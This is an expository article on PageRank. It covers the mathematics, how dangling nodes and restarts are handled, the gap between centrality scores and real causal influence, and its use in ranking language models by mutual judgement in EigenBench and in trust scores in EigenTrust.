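# PageRank as a measure of influence among AI outputs, training data and agent actions

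## How PageRank turns links into scores

PageRank is an algorithm that scores every node in a network based on the links that point to it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed it at Stanford University in 1996 as part of a research project on web search, and it was the first algorithm Google used to order search results. The name refers to both web pages and Page's surname. In the original application, the nodes are web pages and the links are hyperlinks. A page scores well if other high-scoring pages link to it.

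PageRank can also be calculated for networks other than the web. Researchers now run it on networks of genes, roads, software functions and scientific papers. They also run it on AI-related networks, such as language models that grade one another, tools that agents call, or examples in a training set. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of AI agents on the social network Moltbook, uses the equation derived below with the usual settings for the web.

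### From counting links to a random walk

Franceschet (2010), in *PageRank*, explains why counting the links an item receives is too crude a measure of its importance in a network. The count gives a link from an obscure item the same weight as a link from an important one, and it ignores how many links the linking item gives out. The Impact Factor of academic journals has a similar weakness, since it averages the citations to a journal's recent papers regardless of which journals they come from.

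A better method would divide each linking page's score by the number of links on that page, then add up the results. But this definition is circular because computing one score requires knowing the others. A random walk avoids this problem. If a surfer starts on some page and clicks links at random forever, each page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there.

The transition matrix P holds the surfer's probabilities. Its entry in row i and column j is the chance that a surfer now at node i goes next to node j. If i has four outgoing links, each of the four targets gets 1/4. If the links carry weights, each target gets its share of the total weight. Either way the row sums to 1. Now write π for the row of probabilities that the surfer is at each node. Multiplying π by P moves the surfer one step, so scores that have settled down satisfy

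π = πP.

Mathematicians call such a π the stationary distribution of the walk.

In a network of three nodes, A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. C passes its whole score to A, which has no other incoming link, so A and C have equal scores. A splits its score evenly between B and C, so B's score is half of A's. With the total set to 1, the scores are 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. Counting links would rank A and B equally, since each receives one, but PageRank scores A higher because its link comes from a high-scoring node that links nowhere else.

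### Restarts, and the theorem that makes them work

This bare version fails on most real networks. Some nodes, often called dangling nodes, have no outgoing links, so their rows in P are all zeros and a walk that reaches one cannot continue. Dangling nodes are common. *A Survey on PageRank Computing* (Berkhin, 2005) describes a Yahoo web graph from August 2004 in which more than 60% of the pages had not yet been crawled and so had no known outgoing links. About 14% of the crawled pages had none either. A group of pages that link only to one another traps the walk and ends up with all the score. The probabilities may also never settle. If two nodes link only to each other, and the surfer starts at one with probability q and at the other with probability 1−q, the two values swap at every step.

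The Perron–Frobenius theorem (1907–1912) gives the condition for a single answer. Suppose the non-zero entries in a square table of non-negative numbers connect every node to every other, directly or through intermediate nodes. Then there is exactly one set of scores, all positive and adding up to 1, that multiplication by the table changes only by a common factor. That factor is the table's largest eigenvalue, which is 1 when every row sums to 1, so in that case the scores do not change. The theorem does not guarantee that repeated multiplication will arrive at these scores. Berkhin notes that this also requires the network to be aperiodic, which rules out repeating patterns like the two-node swap.

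Page and Brin met both conditions by letting the surfer restart. With probability α, the damping factor, the surfer follows a link. With probability 1−α the surfer jumps to a node drawn from a restart distribution u. The scores then satisfy

π = (1−α)u + απP.

In the simplest case, u gives each of the n nodes probability 1/n. Whatever the links are, the walk can then move from any node to any other, or stay where it is, in a single step, so the theorem applies and the walk settles. A node that receives no links still gets a score of at least (1−α)/n from the restarts.

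For the three-node network with α = 0.85 and uniform restarts, each node starts with 0.15/3 = 0.05, and the equation becomes:

- A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C
- B = 0.05 + 0.425 × A
- C = 0.05 + 0.425 × A + 0.85 × B

The solution is about 0.388 for A, 0.215 for B and 0.397 for C. Restarts break the tie between A and C and raise B's score slightly towards the average.

On three nodes one can solve this by hand. On large networks the usual approach is to guess a set of scores, put the guess through the right-hand side of the equation, and repeat. Here is that process from an equal start:

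| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.192 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
| 4 | 0.395 | 0.199 | 0.406 |
| Limit | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |

*PageRank Beyond the Web* (Gleich, 2014) shows that the repeated updates converge to the true scores by subtracting the updated guess from those scores. The restart term appears in both and cancels, which leaves α times the old error, moved one step along the links. Moving errors along links cannot increase their total size, so each round cuts the total error to at most α times its previous value. The same argument proves that the solution is unique, without using the Perron–Frobenius theorem. With α = 0.85, the distance between any two solutions would have to be at most 0.85 times itself, so it must be zero.

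After k rounds the total error is therefore at most 2αᵏ, whatever the size of the network. According to Franceschet, when α = 0.85, three digits of accuracy take 43 rounds and ten digits take 142. On some networks the error shrinks faster than this bound. In the three-node example it is eventually multiplied by about 0.6 each round, while on the web, according to Berkhin, the factor is α.

At α = 0.85, the surfer follows between five and six links on average before restarting. A higher α gives more weight to the structure of the network, but it slows the computation and makes the scores more sensitive to changes in the links. Berkhin reports that if some pages change their outgoing links, the total change across all scores is at most 2α/(1−α) times the combined score of those pages. This multiplier is about 11 at α = 0.85 and 198 at α = 0.99. Since the total change can never exceed 2, the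 bound at 0.99 is informative only if the altered pages hold less than about 1% of the total score.

People tune α to the problem. Gleich describes a study of pancreatic cancer that used 0.3, chosen by cross-validation, and a study of road traffic that used 0.95. The familiar 0.85 is a convention from web search.

### The score as a sum over walks

There is a second way to write PageRank, which is more useful for thinking about influence. Collect the terms in π on one side and the equation becomes π(I−αP) = (1−α)u, where I is the identity matrix, the table that leaves any set of scores unchanged. Solving for π gives

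π = (1−α)u(I−αP)⁻¹.

The inverse expands in the same way as the geometric series 1/(1−x) = 1 + x + x² + …, so

π = (1−α)u(I + αP + α²P² + α³P³ + …).

The entry of Pᵏ in row i and column j is the probability that a walk starting at i is at j after k steps. A node's score is therefore a weighted sum over all the walks that end there. Each walk's weight is proportional to its probability, multiplied by α for every link in the walk.

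B's score in the example is the sum of the contributions from walks of every length that end at B. Walks of length zero, which are the restarts that land on B, contribute 0.050. Walks of one link (from A) add 0.021, walks of two links (from C by way of A) add 0.018, and walks of three links add 0.023. As longer walks are included, the total approaches 0.215.

B's score of 0.215 can also be divided by where the walks start. Walks from A supply 0.064, walks from C supply 0.054, and walks from B itself supply 0.096. B's own share, nearly half the total, comes from restarts on B and from later returns of those same walks. Bressan, Peserico and Pretto (2016), in *The Power of Local Information in PageRank*, define PageRank through this kind of sum and call the k-step probability the "influence" of one node on another. This describes influence within the walk, but the formula does not show whether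 removing the first node would cause any change in the second.

The sum has infinitely many terms because the network contains cycles. *Ranking pages and the topology of the web* (2011) calculates the weights of walks through a node with two outgoing links, one of which leads around a cycle. The walk that skips the cycle has weight 1, a walk with one lap has weight 1/2, a walk with two laps has weight 1/4, and so on. In the example, a lap from A to C and back has probability 1/2 and crosses two links, so damping applies twice and each lap multiplies a walk's weight by about 0.36.

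### End nodes in a network without cycles

Many of the networks in which a link records use or dependence have no cycles. Removing the link from C to A turns the example into a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a network of one-way links in which no path returns to its start. The longest path, from A through B to C, now has two links. No walk can take three steps, so P³ and all higher powers are zero, and the sum stops after the α² term.

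Damping keeps the sum finite on a network with cycles, but on a DAG the sum is finite regardless, so α only sets how quickly credit fades with distance. The undamped equation π = πP gives no usable scores on a DAG, because only all-zero scores satisfy it. *Spectral Ranking* (Vigna, 2009) uses this same matrix as an example of one whose only eigenvalue is zero.

On a DAG, every walk that does not restart runs into an end node, so the rule for end nodes has a large effect. There are three common ways to handle C, with α = 0.85 and uniform restarts:

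| Rule for C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outgoing links; the walk disappears | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.132 |
| Links to every node | 0.198 | 0.282 | 0.521 |
| Links to itself | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.879 |

If the walk disappears at C, the scores add up to only 0.253, because about three quarters of the probability is lost there. Linking C to every node brings the total back to 1, but Bressan and colleagues point out that this multiplies every score by the same constant, so the ratios between them don't change. Linking C only to itself instead multiplies C's original score by 1/(1−α), or 6.67 at α = 0.85, and leaves the other nodes' scores unchanged. C's score goes from less than twice B's to more than twelve times B's.

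The rule for end nodes can also change the order of the nodes. If a fourth node, D, has no links in or out, it ties with A at the bottom when end nodes link to every node. When end nodes link to themselves, D gets 0.25 and B gets about 0.05, so D, which nothing uses, outranks B, which A uses. *Walking Randomly, Massively, and Efficiently* (2019) proves that self-links and restarts from end nodes are equivalent up to a simple transformation, so anyone who has one set of scores can obtain the other. But someone who reads a top-ten list without checking which rule produced it could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

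Deleting the end nodes, another remedy from the web literature, is worse. Berkhin notes that deletion creates new end nodes. On a DAG, repeating the deletion until no end nodes remain removes the whole network.

The right rule depends on what the walk represents. Gleich recommends the self-link when P describes a flow of information or material that should stay separate from the restarts. He also describes a study of branching storybooks, whose episodes form a DAG. The researchers sent the reader from each ending back to the first page, as a real reader would do. In a dependency graph, where each item links to whatever it needs, the end nodes are the items that need nothing else. Everything else may well depend on them, so the rule for end nodes directly affects the top of the ranking.

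### Choosing the restarts and the direction of the links

Personalised PageRank sends restarts to chosen nodes instead of spreading them uniformly, so the scores measure importance relative to those nodes. If every restart in the original three-node network goes to B, B's score rises from 0.215 to 0.289, while A's falls to 0.327 and C's falls to 0.384. On the DAG, if all restarts go to B and walks that reach C also return to B, A's score is zero because no walk from B reaches A. Scores are therefore no longer guaranteed to be positive, but they are still unique, because the error argument above does not depend on the choice of u.

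Biologists use the restart distribution to clean up noisy experiments. GeneRank, which Gleich describes, bases it on measurements of which genes became more or less active under an experimental condition, then runs the walk on a network of known relationships between genes. A gene that showed no visible response still gets a high score if it is close to many genes that responded.

Gleich shows that letting the walk disappear at end nodes and rescaling afterwards is equivalent to sending it from those nodes to the restart distribution. This is the same as linking each end node to every node only if restarts are uniform, so personalised PageRank needs a stated rule for end nodes. He observes that many authors never state one, which means they use the restart distribution by default.

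The direction of the links matters even more. Reverse PageRank flips every link and recomputes P, so each node divides its score among the nodes that originally linked to it. This reverses the ranking on the three-node DAG, with A at 0.521, B still at 0.282 and C at 0.198.

Vigna argues that the direction in which score flows should depend on what a link means. If a link from i to j means that i endorses j, score should flow from i to j. If it means that i influences j, or beats j in a match, score should flow from j to i. In the Linux kernel, the two directions give very different rankings, both of which are reasonable measures of a function's importance. The kernel's roughly 300,000 functions form a network in which each function links to the functions it calls. In a study that Gleich summarises, the highest PageRank went to utilities such as printk, which prints messages and is called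 by code all over the kernel. The highest reverse PageRank went to routines such as start_kernel, which starts the system.

### Ancestors

Most of the method is older than the web. Vigna traces the idea to chess tournaments. In 1873 the Austrian player Oscar Gelbfuhs proposed rescoring each player as the sum of the scores of the opponents they had beaten, plus half the scores of those they had drawn with, and then repeating the procedure. Edmund Landau pointed out in 1895 that the ranking depends on how many times the procedure is repeated, and proposed using scores that the procedure only multiplies by a common factor. In 1915 he gave an example, from Perron, in which small changes to the results produced paradoxical rankings.

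Sociologists developed the same idea independently. In 1949 John Seeley measured children's popularity by the popularity of the children who chose them, and scaled each child's choices to sum to 1, as in P. Leo Katz introduced damping in 1953 by counting all the paths that lead to a person and giving longer ones less weight, but he did not divide a person's influence among their outgoing links. In 1965 Charles Hubbell added a term for status that comes from outside the network, which became u. By 1991 Noah Friedkin had a measure almost identical to PageRank with uniform restarts. EigenTrust, a later, related method, applies the recursion to trust ratings.

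Franceschet and Vigna disagree about whether Wassily Leontief's 1941 model of an economy is an ancestor of PageRank. Leontief's model solves for prices at which every industry's revenue covers the cost of its inputs, and the equation for those prices has the same form as π = πP. Franceschet includes the model in the family because of that resemblance, while granting that Leontief had no interest in ranking industries. Vigna accepts the algebra but calls the connection a "red herring" because the goods are of different kinds, so their prices do not rank them. Vigna seems right that sharing an equation does not make the two methods the same, since a price that balances revenue and costs does not measure standing.

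### One calculation, many meanings

Gleich is right that the mathematics of PageRank applies to "any graph or network in any domain." The results on existence, uniqueness and speed need only a transition matrix, a restart distribution and a value of α between 0 and 1, whatever the nodes represent. His survey covers chemistry, neuroscience, sports, literature and other fields.

The score does not mean the same thing in every domain, as his own examples show. Researchers who tried to recover the hierarchy of neurons in the worm *C. elegans* got poor results from PageRank and better ones from Katz's score. They suspected that influence in their model ran the wrong way. Ecologists who adapted the method to food webs had to reverse the flow of importance between species and use restarts to represent nutrients that the system loses and recycles. PageRank was not among the best predictors of which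 scientists would write papers together, though Katz's score was.

PageRank sometimes adds little to a count of links. If links have no direction, a random walk without restarts on a connected network spends time at each node in exact proportion to its number of links. Even on the web, PageRank may not beat a count. Gleich cites what was perhaps the only large published test of PageRank inside a search engine, a 2007 study in which it did worse than a count of incoming links.

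PageRank assumes that a link is an endorsement, but spammers were posting links in the comment sections of respected newspapers, and PageRank treated those links as if the newspapers had made them. The major web companies introduced a tag, nofollow, that a site can use to mark a link as not an endorsement. As Gleich describes Google's handling of the tag, a page with three ordinary links and two tagged ones passes a fifth of its score along each ordinary link and nothing along the tagged ones. The equation produces scores whether or not spam links are included, so people had to decide which links were endorsements.

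## When a high score means real influence

In many networks, no link is an endorsement. A report that uses a spreadsheet is not voting for it, and a program that calls a function expresses no view of the function's quality. People who rank the items in such a network usually want to know which ones the result depends on. The direct way to find out is to take an item away and run the system again. The change in the outcome is the item's removal effect. If v(N) is the outcome with all the items in place, the removal effect of item i is

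v(N) − v(N without i).

The formula leaves some choices open, such as whether to delete a document or replace it with a random one. These are different experiments, and a system that can search for a substitute may recover from either change.

Dablander and Hinne (2019), in *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, define a node's importance in much the same way, as "the extent to which manipulating it alters the functioning of the network." They use storks to show why manipulation matters. The number of storks and the number of human births rise and fall together, perhaps because economic development drives both. A network built from correlations could well link storks to babies, but bringing in more storks would not change the number of births. In the notation of causal inference, do(Z = z) means that someone sets Z to the value z, instead of merely observing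 it there. The average causal effect of Z on Y is then

E[Y | do(Z = z+1)] − E[Y | do(Z = z)],

where E stands for the expected value.

PageRank uses the links as they stand and involves no interventions, so reading a score as influence requires assuming that effects travel through the network as PageRank's weight does. This is true of some systems, but not of many others. PageRank divides a node's weight among its links and passes on a fixed proportion at each step. No link can carry a negative amount, and the contributions of different paths add up.

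### What flows along the links

Borgatti (2005) argued in *Centrality and network flow* that every centrality measure assumes that something flows through the network in a particular way. He classified flows by the routes they take and by how they spread. Some flows take only shortest paths. Others can take any route that doesn't repeat a node, or any route that doesn't repeat a link, while a walk can repeat both. A parcel moves by transfer because it can be in only one place at a time. Information spreads by copying, because the sender still has it afterwards, and the copies may go to one neighbour at a time or to all of them at once.

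Borgatti treats a centrality score as a prediction about flow through a network, such as how often traffic reaches a node or how soon it arrives. A formula that assumes one kind of flow gives what he calls the "wrong" answer when applied to another. He adds that the most commonly used measures do not suit most of the flows researchers care about.

*A systematic evaluation of assumptions in centrality measures by empirical flow data* (Bockholt and Zweig, 2021) gives an example from a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another in as few steps as possible. Apple is three links from Train, for instance through Horse and Scientific classification. All five recorded players took longer routes through Food. Because Food is not on any shortest path between the two articles, a score that counts shortest paths gives it no credit for this pair.

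PageRank's surfer can revisit nodes and links but is in only one place at a time, so a node with four outgoing links sends only a quarter of its weight along each. Errors do not divide in this way. If a report draws on four sources and one contains a false figure, the whole figure can end up in the report, however many other sources it uses.

Even on the web, PageRank's random surfer is a poor model of real people. The model assumes that users are equally likely to follow any link on a page, to stop at any page and to start again at any page. *Agents, Bookmarks and Clicks* (2010) reports that traffic data contradict all three assumptions. The paper proposes a model in which users restart from bookmarks, favouring those they visit most.

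Bockholt and Zweig tested how much a mismatch matters in practice, using four datasets of real movements through networks. They took two standard measures, closeness (based on a node's distance from the others) and betweenness (which counts the shortest paths through a node), and replaced the assumptions behind them, one by one, with what the traffic actually did. Overall the rankings held up fairly well, but individual nodes moved a long way, including some near the top. This is reassuring if the goal is a rough ordering of a thousand items, but much less so if someone intends to act on the first three.

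Drawing a network also assumes that a node that affects a second node affects whatever the second node affects. In *Analysis of network flows in complex networks*, Bockholt calls this the most important assumption behind using a network. Dependency graphs often violate it. For example, a report may take one table from a book that cites a census for a different table. The census then gets credit for the report through the book, although the report would be the same without the census.

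### An answer with four inputs

This example shows what happens when the assumptions fail. An answer F uses four documents, X1, X2, X3 and Y. The three X documents all repeat one fact from a source Z, so F needs only one of them. Y contains a different fact that F also needs. Each item links to what it uses, so F links to all four documents and each X document links to Z.

If a walk starts at F with α = 0.85 and F's score is set to 1, each of the four documents gets 0.85/4 = 0.2125. Z receives the damped score of all three X's, 3 × 0.85 × 0.2125, or about 0.542.

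| Item | Score | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 0.2125 each | None |
| Y | 0.2125 | The answer fails |
| Z | 0.542 | The answer fails |

Y has the same score as each X, but removing Y breaks the answer, while removing one X has no effect. The links from F are identical in both cases, so the network doesn't show that the X's can replace one another or that Y has no substitute.

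Z comes out on top, which looks like a success, but its lead over Y comes from the copies. The scores change with the number of X documents:

| Number of X's | Each X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.361 |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.2125 | 0.542 |
| 9 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.650 |

F depends equally on Y and Z in every row. With one copy of the fact, Y outranks Z, but with nine copies Z has more than seven times Y's score. Anyone could promote Z by publishing more copies, and duplicated training data raises the same problem even when nobody intends it.

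Removal effects can understate the influence of redundant items. Each X has a removal effect of zero, but removing all three breaks the answer. One remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. It adds the items in every order, credits each one with the change it makes when added, and averages over the orders. Suppose Z is always available and a working answer is worth 1. Y completes the answer unless it arrives first, so Y gets 0.75. If Y arrives first, the next X completes the answer, so the three X's share the remaining 0.25 and get about 0.083 each. Y therefore gets nine times the credit of each X, whereas the walk scores them equally.

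Redundancy also affects which items to pick as a group. Bi, Jiao and Zhou (2025), in *Performances and Correlations of Centrality Measures in Complex Networks*, tested 16 measures, not including PageRank, by simulating epidemics on 80 real networks. They tested how well each measure identified the single nodes from which an infection would spread furthest, and how far an infection would spread from the measure's top 50 nodes together. Measures that did well on one task tended to do badly on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.42 between the two sets of results. The reason seems to be overlap between the nodes that the top spreaders infect. In a network of 3,665 nodes, the top 1% under two of the best single-node measures were close together, so they would mostly have infected the same neighbours. The top 1% under two measures that were better at choosing groups were scattered across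 the network.

Y and Z illustrate joint necessity. Each is indispensable, so each has a removal effect equal to the whole value of the answer, and the two effects add up to twice that value. The walk cannot produce this total, because F passes only 0.85 of its weight to all its direct inputs combined. A single indispensable input would get the full 0.85, while ten would get 0.085 each, although losing any one of them would do just as much damage. Dividing the weight makes sense for sharing out a fixed payment, but much less sense for predicting what will break.

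Some measures build removal into the score. *Zoo of Centralities* (Shvydun, 2025), a catalogue of over 400 node metrics, lists a class of "vitality" measures, which compare some property of the network with and without a given node. These measures are calculated from the graph, and only rerunning the system would show whether removing a node changes its answer. For example, deleting X1 cuts the number of routes from F to Z from three to two, so a measure that counts routes would register a loss even though the answer would be unchanged.

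### Links that do harm

F could also have a fifth input, H, an out-of-date document that makes the answer less accurate. F would then have five links, so each direct input, including H, would get 0.17. Y and H would have the same score, even though removing Y ruins the answer and removing H improves it.

Putting a minus sign in the transition matrix does not fix this, because the surfer cannot follow a link with a negative probability and the Perron–Frobenius theorem needs non-negative entries. Taking absolute values makes the calculation work again but counts harm as importance. That may be acceptable to someone looking for anything that affects the outcome, good or bad. Dropping the negative links can remove positive influence too. If one node suppresses a second node that suppresses a third, the first node helps the third, and that help is lost when the two negative links are deleted.

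Measures that don't rely on a random walk can keep the signs of link weights. Psychologists who study networks of symptoms use both strength, which adds up the absolute weights of a node's links, and expected influence, which adds up the signed weights. A node with links of +0.5 and −0.5 has a strength of 1 and an expected influence of 0.

### When adding up paths is exact

There is one kind of system in which summing over paths gives exactly the right effect. Suppose every node's value is a weighted sum of the values of the nodes it depends on, plus an input of its own. Let B be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the amount by which i rises when j rises by one unit. With x for the column of values and e for the column of own inputs,

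x = Bx + e, so x = (I − B)⁻¹e = (I + B + B² + B³ + …)e.

This is the same kind of sum as in PageRank, but here each term has a physical meaning. B holds the direct effects, B² the effects through one intermediate node, and so on.

Suppose that in a DAG, A depends on B and C, and B depends on C. A one-unit rise in C raises A directly by 0.5 and raises B by 0.8, and a one-unit rise in B raises A by 0.3. The total effect of C on A is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.74, so if C is 2, setting it to zero lowers A by 1.48. The same calculation works with negative links. If the direct effect were −0.24 instead of 0.5, the two paths would cancel, and an experimenter who changed C would see no change in A.

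PageRank rescales each row to sum to 1, which discards the size of the effects. If A became ten times as sensitive to both its inputs, B and C, it would still divide its weight between them in the same proportions, so no PageRank score would change.

There is nevertheless a system for which PageRank itself is exact. Suppose each person in a group forms an opinion by mixing a starting view with the average opinion of the people they listen to, giving the starting view a weight of 1−α and the others a weight of α. In the notation already used for PageRank,

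x = (1−α)e + αPx, so x = (1−α)(I − αP)⁻¹e.

The table that turns starting views into final opinions also appears in the PageRank formula. Averaging its rows gives each person's PageRank with uniform restarts. In the three-node network with a cycle, B's score was 0.215, so raising B's starting view by one unit raises the average final opinion by 0.215. If all the restarts go to A instead, B's score measures B's effect on A's final opinion alone. A person who listens to nobody keeps their starting view, which corresponds to linking an end node to itself.

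In this system, α is the weight people give to others, so it should be measured, and there is no reason to expect it to be 0.85. A PageRank score measures an effect only if every node averages its inputs with known weights and places the same weight on its own starting value as every other node does. F doesn't meet these conditions, because it needs one X and Y, and a second X adds nothing.

In *How to choose the most appropriate centrality measure?*, Chebotarev and Gubanov (2020) observe that when researchers have a detailed mathematical model of a process, a suitable measure may follow from its equations. The averaging model is an example. Without such a model, they suggest asking a specialist to compare nodes in very small graphs, then discarding every measure that disagrees with the specialist's answers. They built such a questionnaire for 40 measures. They found some of PageRank's orderings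 of nodes in these graphs counterintuitive and had trouble thinking of an application that would call for them.

Many nonlinear systems behave almost linearly under small changes, so a path sum with measured strengths can be a good local estimate. Attribution graphs, which trace a language model's computation on a single input, rely on this kind of approximation. But removing a node is usually a large change, and the estimate may be inaccurate for it.

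### Testing centrality against known causes

Dablander and Hinne tested how well centrality reflects causal influence when the true causes are known. They generated random DAGs of 10 to 50 nodes, using four common network types and nine density levels. Each node's value was a weighted sum of its parents' values plus random noise. The link weights were drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.5, so a little over a quarter of the links had negative effects. They generated 5,000 observations from each DAG and repeated each setting 500 times.

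They then set the true DAG aside and estimated an undirected network from the observations, as researchers in psychology and neuroscience often do. A link in such a network means that two quantities remain correlated when all the others are held fixed. They computed five centralities for each node: its number of links, the total strength of those links, closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality. Eigenvector centrality makes a node's score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores. Unlike PageRank, it has no restarts and doesn't divide a node's score among its links.

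The study measured a node's true influence by cutting all its outgoing links in the DAG, replacing its contribution to its children with random values from the same distribution, and measuring how much the whole system's behaviour changed. This is close to a removal effect. For most of the centralities, the rank correlation with influence was 0.3 to 0.5 on average, though individual runs often ranged from about −0.1 to 0.7. In larger networks, the correlation fell as links became denser and eventually turned negative. In most settings, the node with the highest centrality was no more likely to be the most influential than a node chosen at random.

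Part of the explanation is that the undirected network does not distinguish causes from effects. Estimating it also adds a link between two unrelated nodes that both affect a third, because they become correlated once the third is held fixed. Dablander and Hinne suggest that this inflates the scores of nodes near the bottom of the DAG, which have many causes and few effects.

Eigenvector centrality did much better, and improved as the networks became denser. Dablander and Hinne tentatively suggest that the extra weight at the bottom passes back up to the causes, because a node's score rises with the scores of its neighbours. However, the steep improvement disappeared when the mean link weight was 0 instead of 0.3. They consider 0.3 more realistic, but have no strong view about which weights are typical, and say this will vary by field.

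They did not test PageRank. On an undirected network, it seems more likely to do poorly than to share eigenvector centrality's success, although both measures reward links from high-scoring nodes. Without restarts, PageRank on such a network ranks nodes by the total weight of their links, which is the strength measure that did poorly here. Restarts would change the scores somewhat, but they seem unlikely to make the ranking succeed.

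The experiment applies almost directly to networks whose links record similarity or correlation. It is a weaker warning for networks where the direction of every link is known, as when a program lists the libraries it calls. Causes and effects aren't confused in these networks, but redundancy and joint necessity are still problems.

Results from patients are no more encouraging. Some psychologists regard a disorder as a network of symptoms that cause one another, and hope that treating the most central symptom will relieve the rest. Spiller, Levi and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the centrality hypothesis in cross-sectional between-subject networks*, examined 710 veterans before and after treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. They tested whether a symptom's centrality before treatment predicted how closely its change tracked the change in all the others. Of three centrality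 measures, only expected influence did, and not when they excluded amnesia, a symptom known to behave unusually in this disorder. A symptom's average severity and the number of patients who did not report it at all were both better predictors, and neither requires a network to calculate.

This is weaker evidence than an intervention would provide, because symptoms can improve together for unrelated reasons. The number of symptoms also limits the test, since each counts as one observation. Spiller and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting even a strong relationship would take at least 21 symptoms. At the time, no study had compared treating central symptoms with treating peripheral ones.

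### Why old nodes score high

Age also makes PageRank scores differ from influence. Scientific papers cite work that already exists, so a walk that follows citations can only move back in time until it restarts. Suppose five papers each cite only the paper before. The four older papers have one citation each, so they tie on link count. With the newest paper's score set to 1, the PageRank scores from newest to oldest are 1, 1.85, 2.57, 3.19 and 3.71.

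In *Ranking nodes in growing networks*, Mariani, Medo and Zhang (2015) found this bias in 450,056 physics papers published from 1893 to 2009, with about 4.7 million citations among them. They compared PageRank with total relevance, their estimate of each paper's appeal. To calculate it, they divided a paper's share of new citations in each period by the share it would have received if new citations had gone to papers in proportion to their existing ones, then added up these ratios over time. Total relevance had a correlation of 0.19 with PageRank and 0.49 with a plain citation count.

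Total relevance is calculated from incoming citations, which may give the citation count an advantage. But the same pattern appeared in simulations, where Mariani and colleagues assigned each node a quality in advance. In their main model, a node attracts links according to its quality, its existing links and its age. PageRank never recovered quality better than a link count did.

PageRank can also favour recent nodes. This happens when nodes keep creating links throughout their lives but lose their appeal quickly. Old nodes then link to nodes of every age, while new nodes link mostly to other new ones, so a surfer who reaches the recent part of the network tends to stay there. The age bias is smallest when nodes lose their appeal and stop creating links at similar rates. Digg, a social news site whose users could follow one another, came closer to this balance, and there PageRank did only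 slightly worse than a count of followers.

Mariani and colleagues built a second model in which high-quality nodes prefer to link to other high-quality nodes, as PageRank assumes. In this model, PageRank clearly outperformed the link count when the two rates were similar, but still did worse when they were far apart. Mariani and colleagues recommend estimating both rates from the data and simulating a network with those rates before relying on PageRank. This requires knowing when each link was made.

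When items in a dependency graph list their inputs only once, at creation, all links point to older items, as in the citation network. Whether a high score for old items is a mistake depends on what the links mean. If each later item in the five-item chain could not work without the one before it, removing the oldest would break the other four, removing the next would break three, and PageRank's ranking would be correct. Citations usually don't indicate this kind of dependence, since a physics paper would usually still hold up without an old paper it cites.

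## Language models scored by one another's judgements

When a link records an explicit verdict, PageRank's original assumption that a link is an endorsement is literally true. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for ranking language models by how well their answers fit a written list of values, such as kindness or conservatism. The method is designed for traits on which reasonable judges can disagree, so there is no answer key. The models judge one another, and approval from a high-scoring model counts for more.

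### From paired answers to a trust matrix

A run needs a group of models, a set of scenarios and a list of criteria that Chang and colleagues call a constitution. Most of the scenarios are questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. Two models answer a question without seeing the criteria. A model picked at random from the group then acts as judge. It reads the criteria, comments on each answer separately, and either chooses one or declares a tie. It does not see which models wrote the answers, though one answer may be its own.

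In an example from Chang and colleagues' conference talk, two models were asked how humans will become extinct. DeepSeek v3's answer was a joke that they would "trip over their own shoelaces", while Grok 4's was more reflective. The judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, chose Grok 4's answer as the more compassionate.

Each judge sees every pair of answers in both orders, and contradictory choices count as a tie. This precaution is necessary because GPT 4.1 Nano chose whichever answer came first in 42% of pairs, and in 24% when it commented on the answers before choosing.

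The comparisons go into a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into strengths. If s_ij is the strength of model j according to judge i, then the judge prefers j to k with probability s_ij/(s_ij + s_ik). EigenBench adds a term for ties. It also builds each strength from two lists of numbers, one for what the judge pays attention to and one for the character of the model's answers. Leaving ties aside, the entries of the trust matrix T are

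T_ij = s_ij / (s_i1 + s_i2 + … + s_iN).

A judge that gives three models strengths of 4, 2 and 2 has the row 0.5, 0.25, 0.25. Each entry estimates the chance that the judge would pick that model's answer as the best of all N. The rows sum to 1, so T is a transition matrix, and the scores are its stationary distribution:

t = tT.

Every entry of the matrix is positive, so the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees a single solution without restarts. Chang and colleagues replace the random surfer with a rotating judge, which picks the model that best answered the latest question as the next judge. A model's score is the share of time it would spend as judge. For display, they convert scores to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, and a model with exactly 1/N of the total gets 1500.

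### EigenTrust and Eigenmorality

The step from T to t is an older algorithm called EigenTrust. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* for file-sharing networks in which some users passed off fake files as real. Each user, or peer, scores every other peer by the number of good downloads from it minus the number of bad ones, sets negative scores to zero, and scales the scores to sum to 1. The algorithm then gives more weight to ratings from trusted peers, assuming that peers who are honest about files are probably honest about their ratings too.

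EigenTrust's restarts go to a few peers trusted from the outset, such as the network's designers. Kamvar and colleagues call these peers essential. In a simulation where 40% of peers were malicious and colluded, about 87% of downloads were fake without the scores and about 10% with them. Without the pre-trusted peers, collusion raised the malicious peers' scores considerably. In 2007, Donato, Paniccia and colleagues found that EigenTrust resisted three kinds of attack but did poorly against a coalition of two kinds of malicious peer. Kamvar and colleagues describe such a coalition, in which one group gains trust by serving real files and uses it to promote a group that serves fakes.

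The EigenTrust paper also acknowledges that, because each peer's ratings are scaled to add up to one, two peers with equal trust may both be excellent or both be mediocre. EigenBench has the same limitation, since a judge's trust scores must add up to one even if it finds all the models unkind.

Chang and colleagues took their inspiration for EigenBench from Aaronson's blog post *Eigenmorality*, which defines moral people circularly, as those who cooperate with other moral people and refuse to cooperate with immoral ones. Aaronson resolves the circularity as PageRank does, by giving people more credit for cooperating with those who have more credit themselves. In EigenBench, a model instead earns credit when high-scoring models rate it highly.

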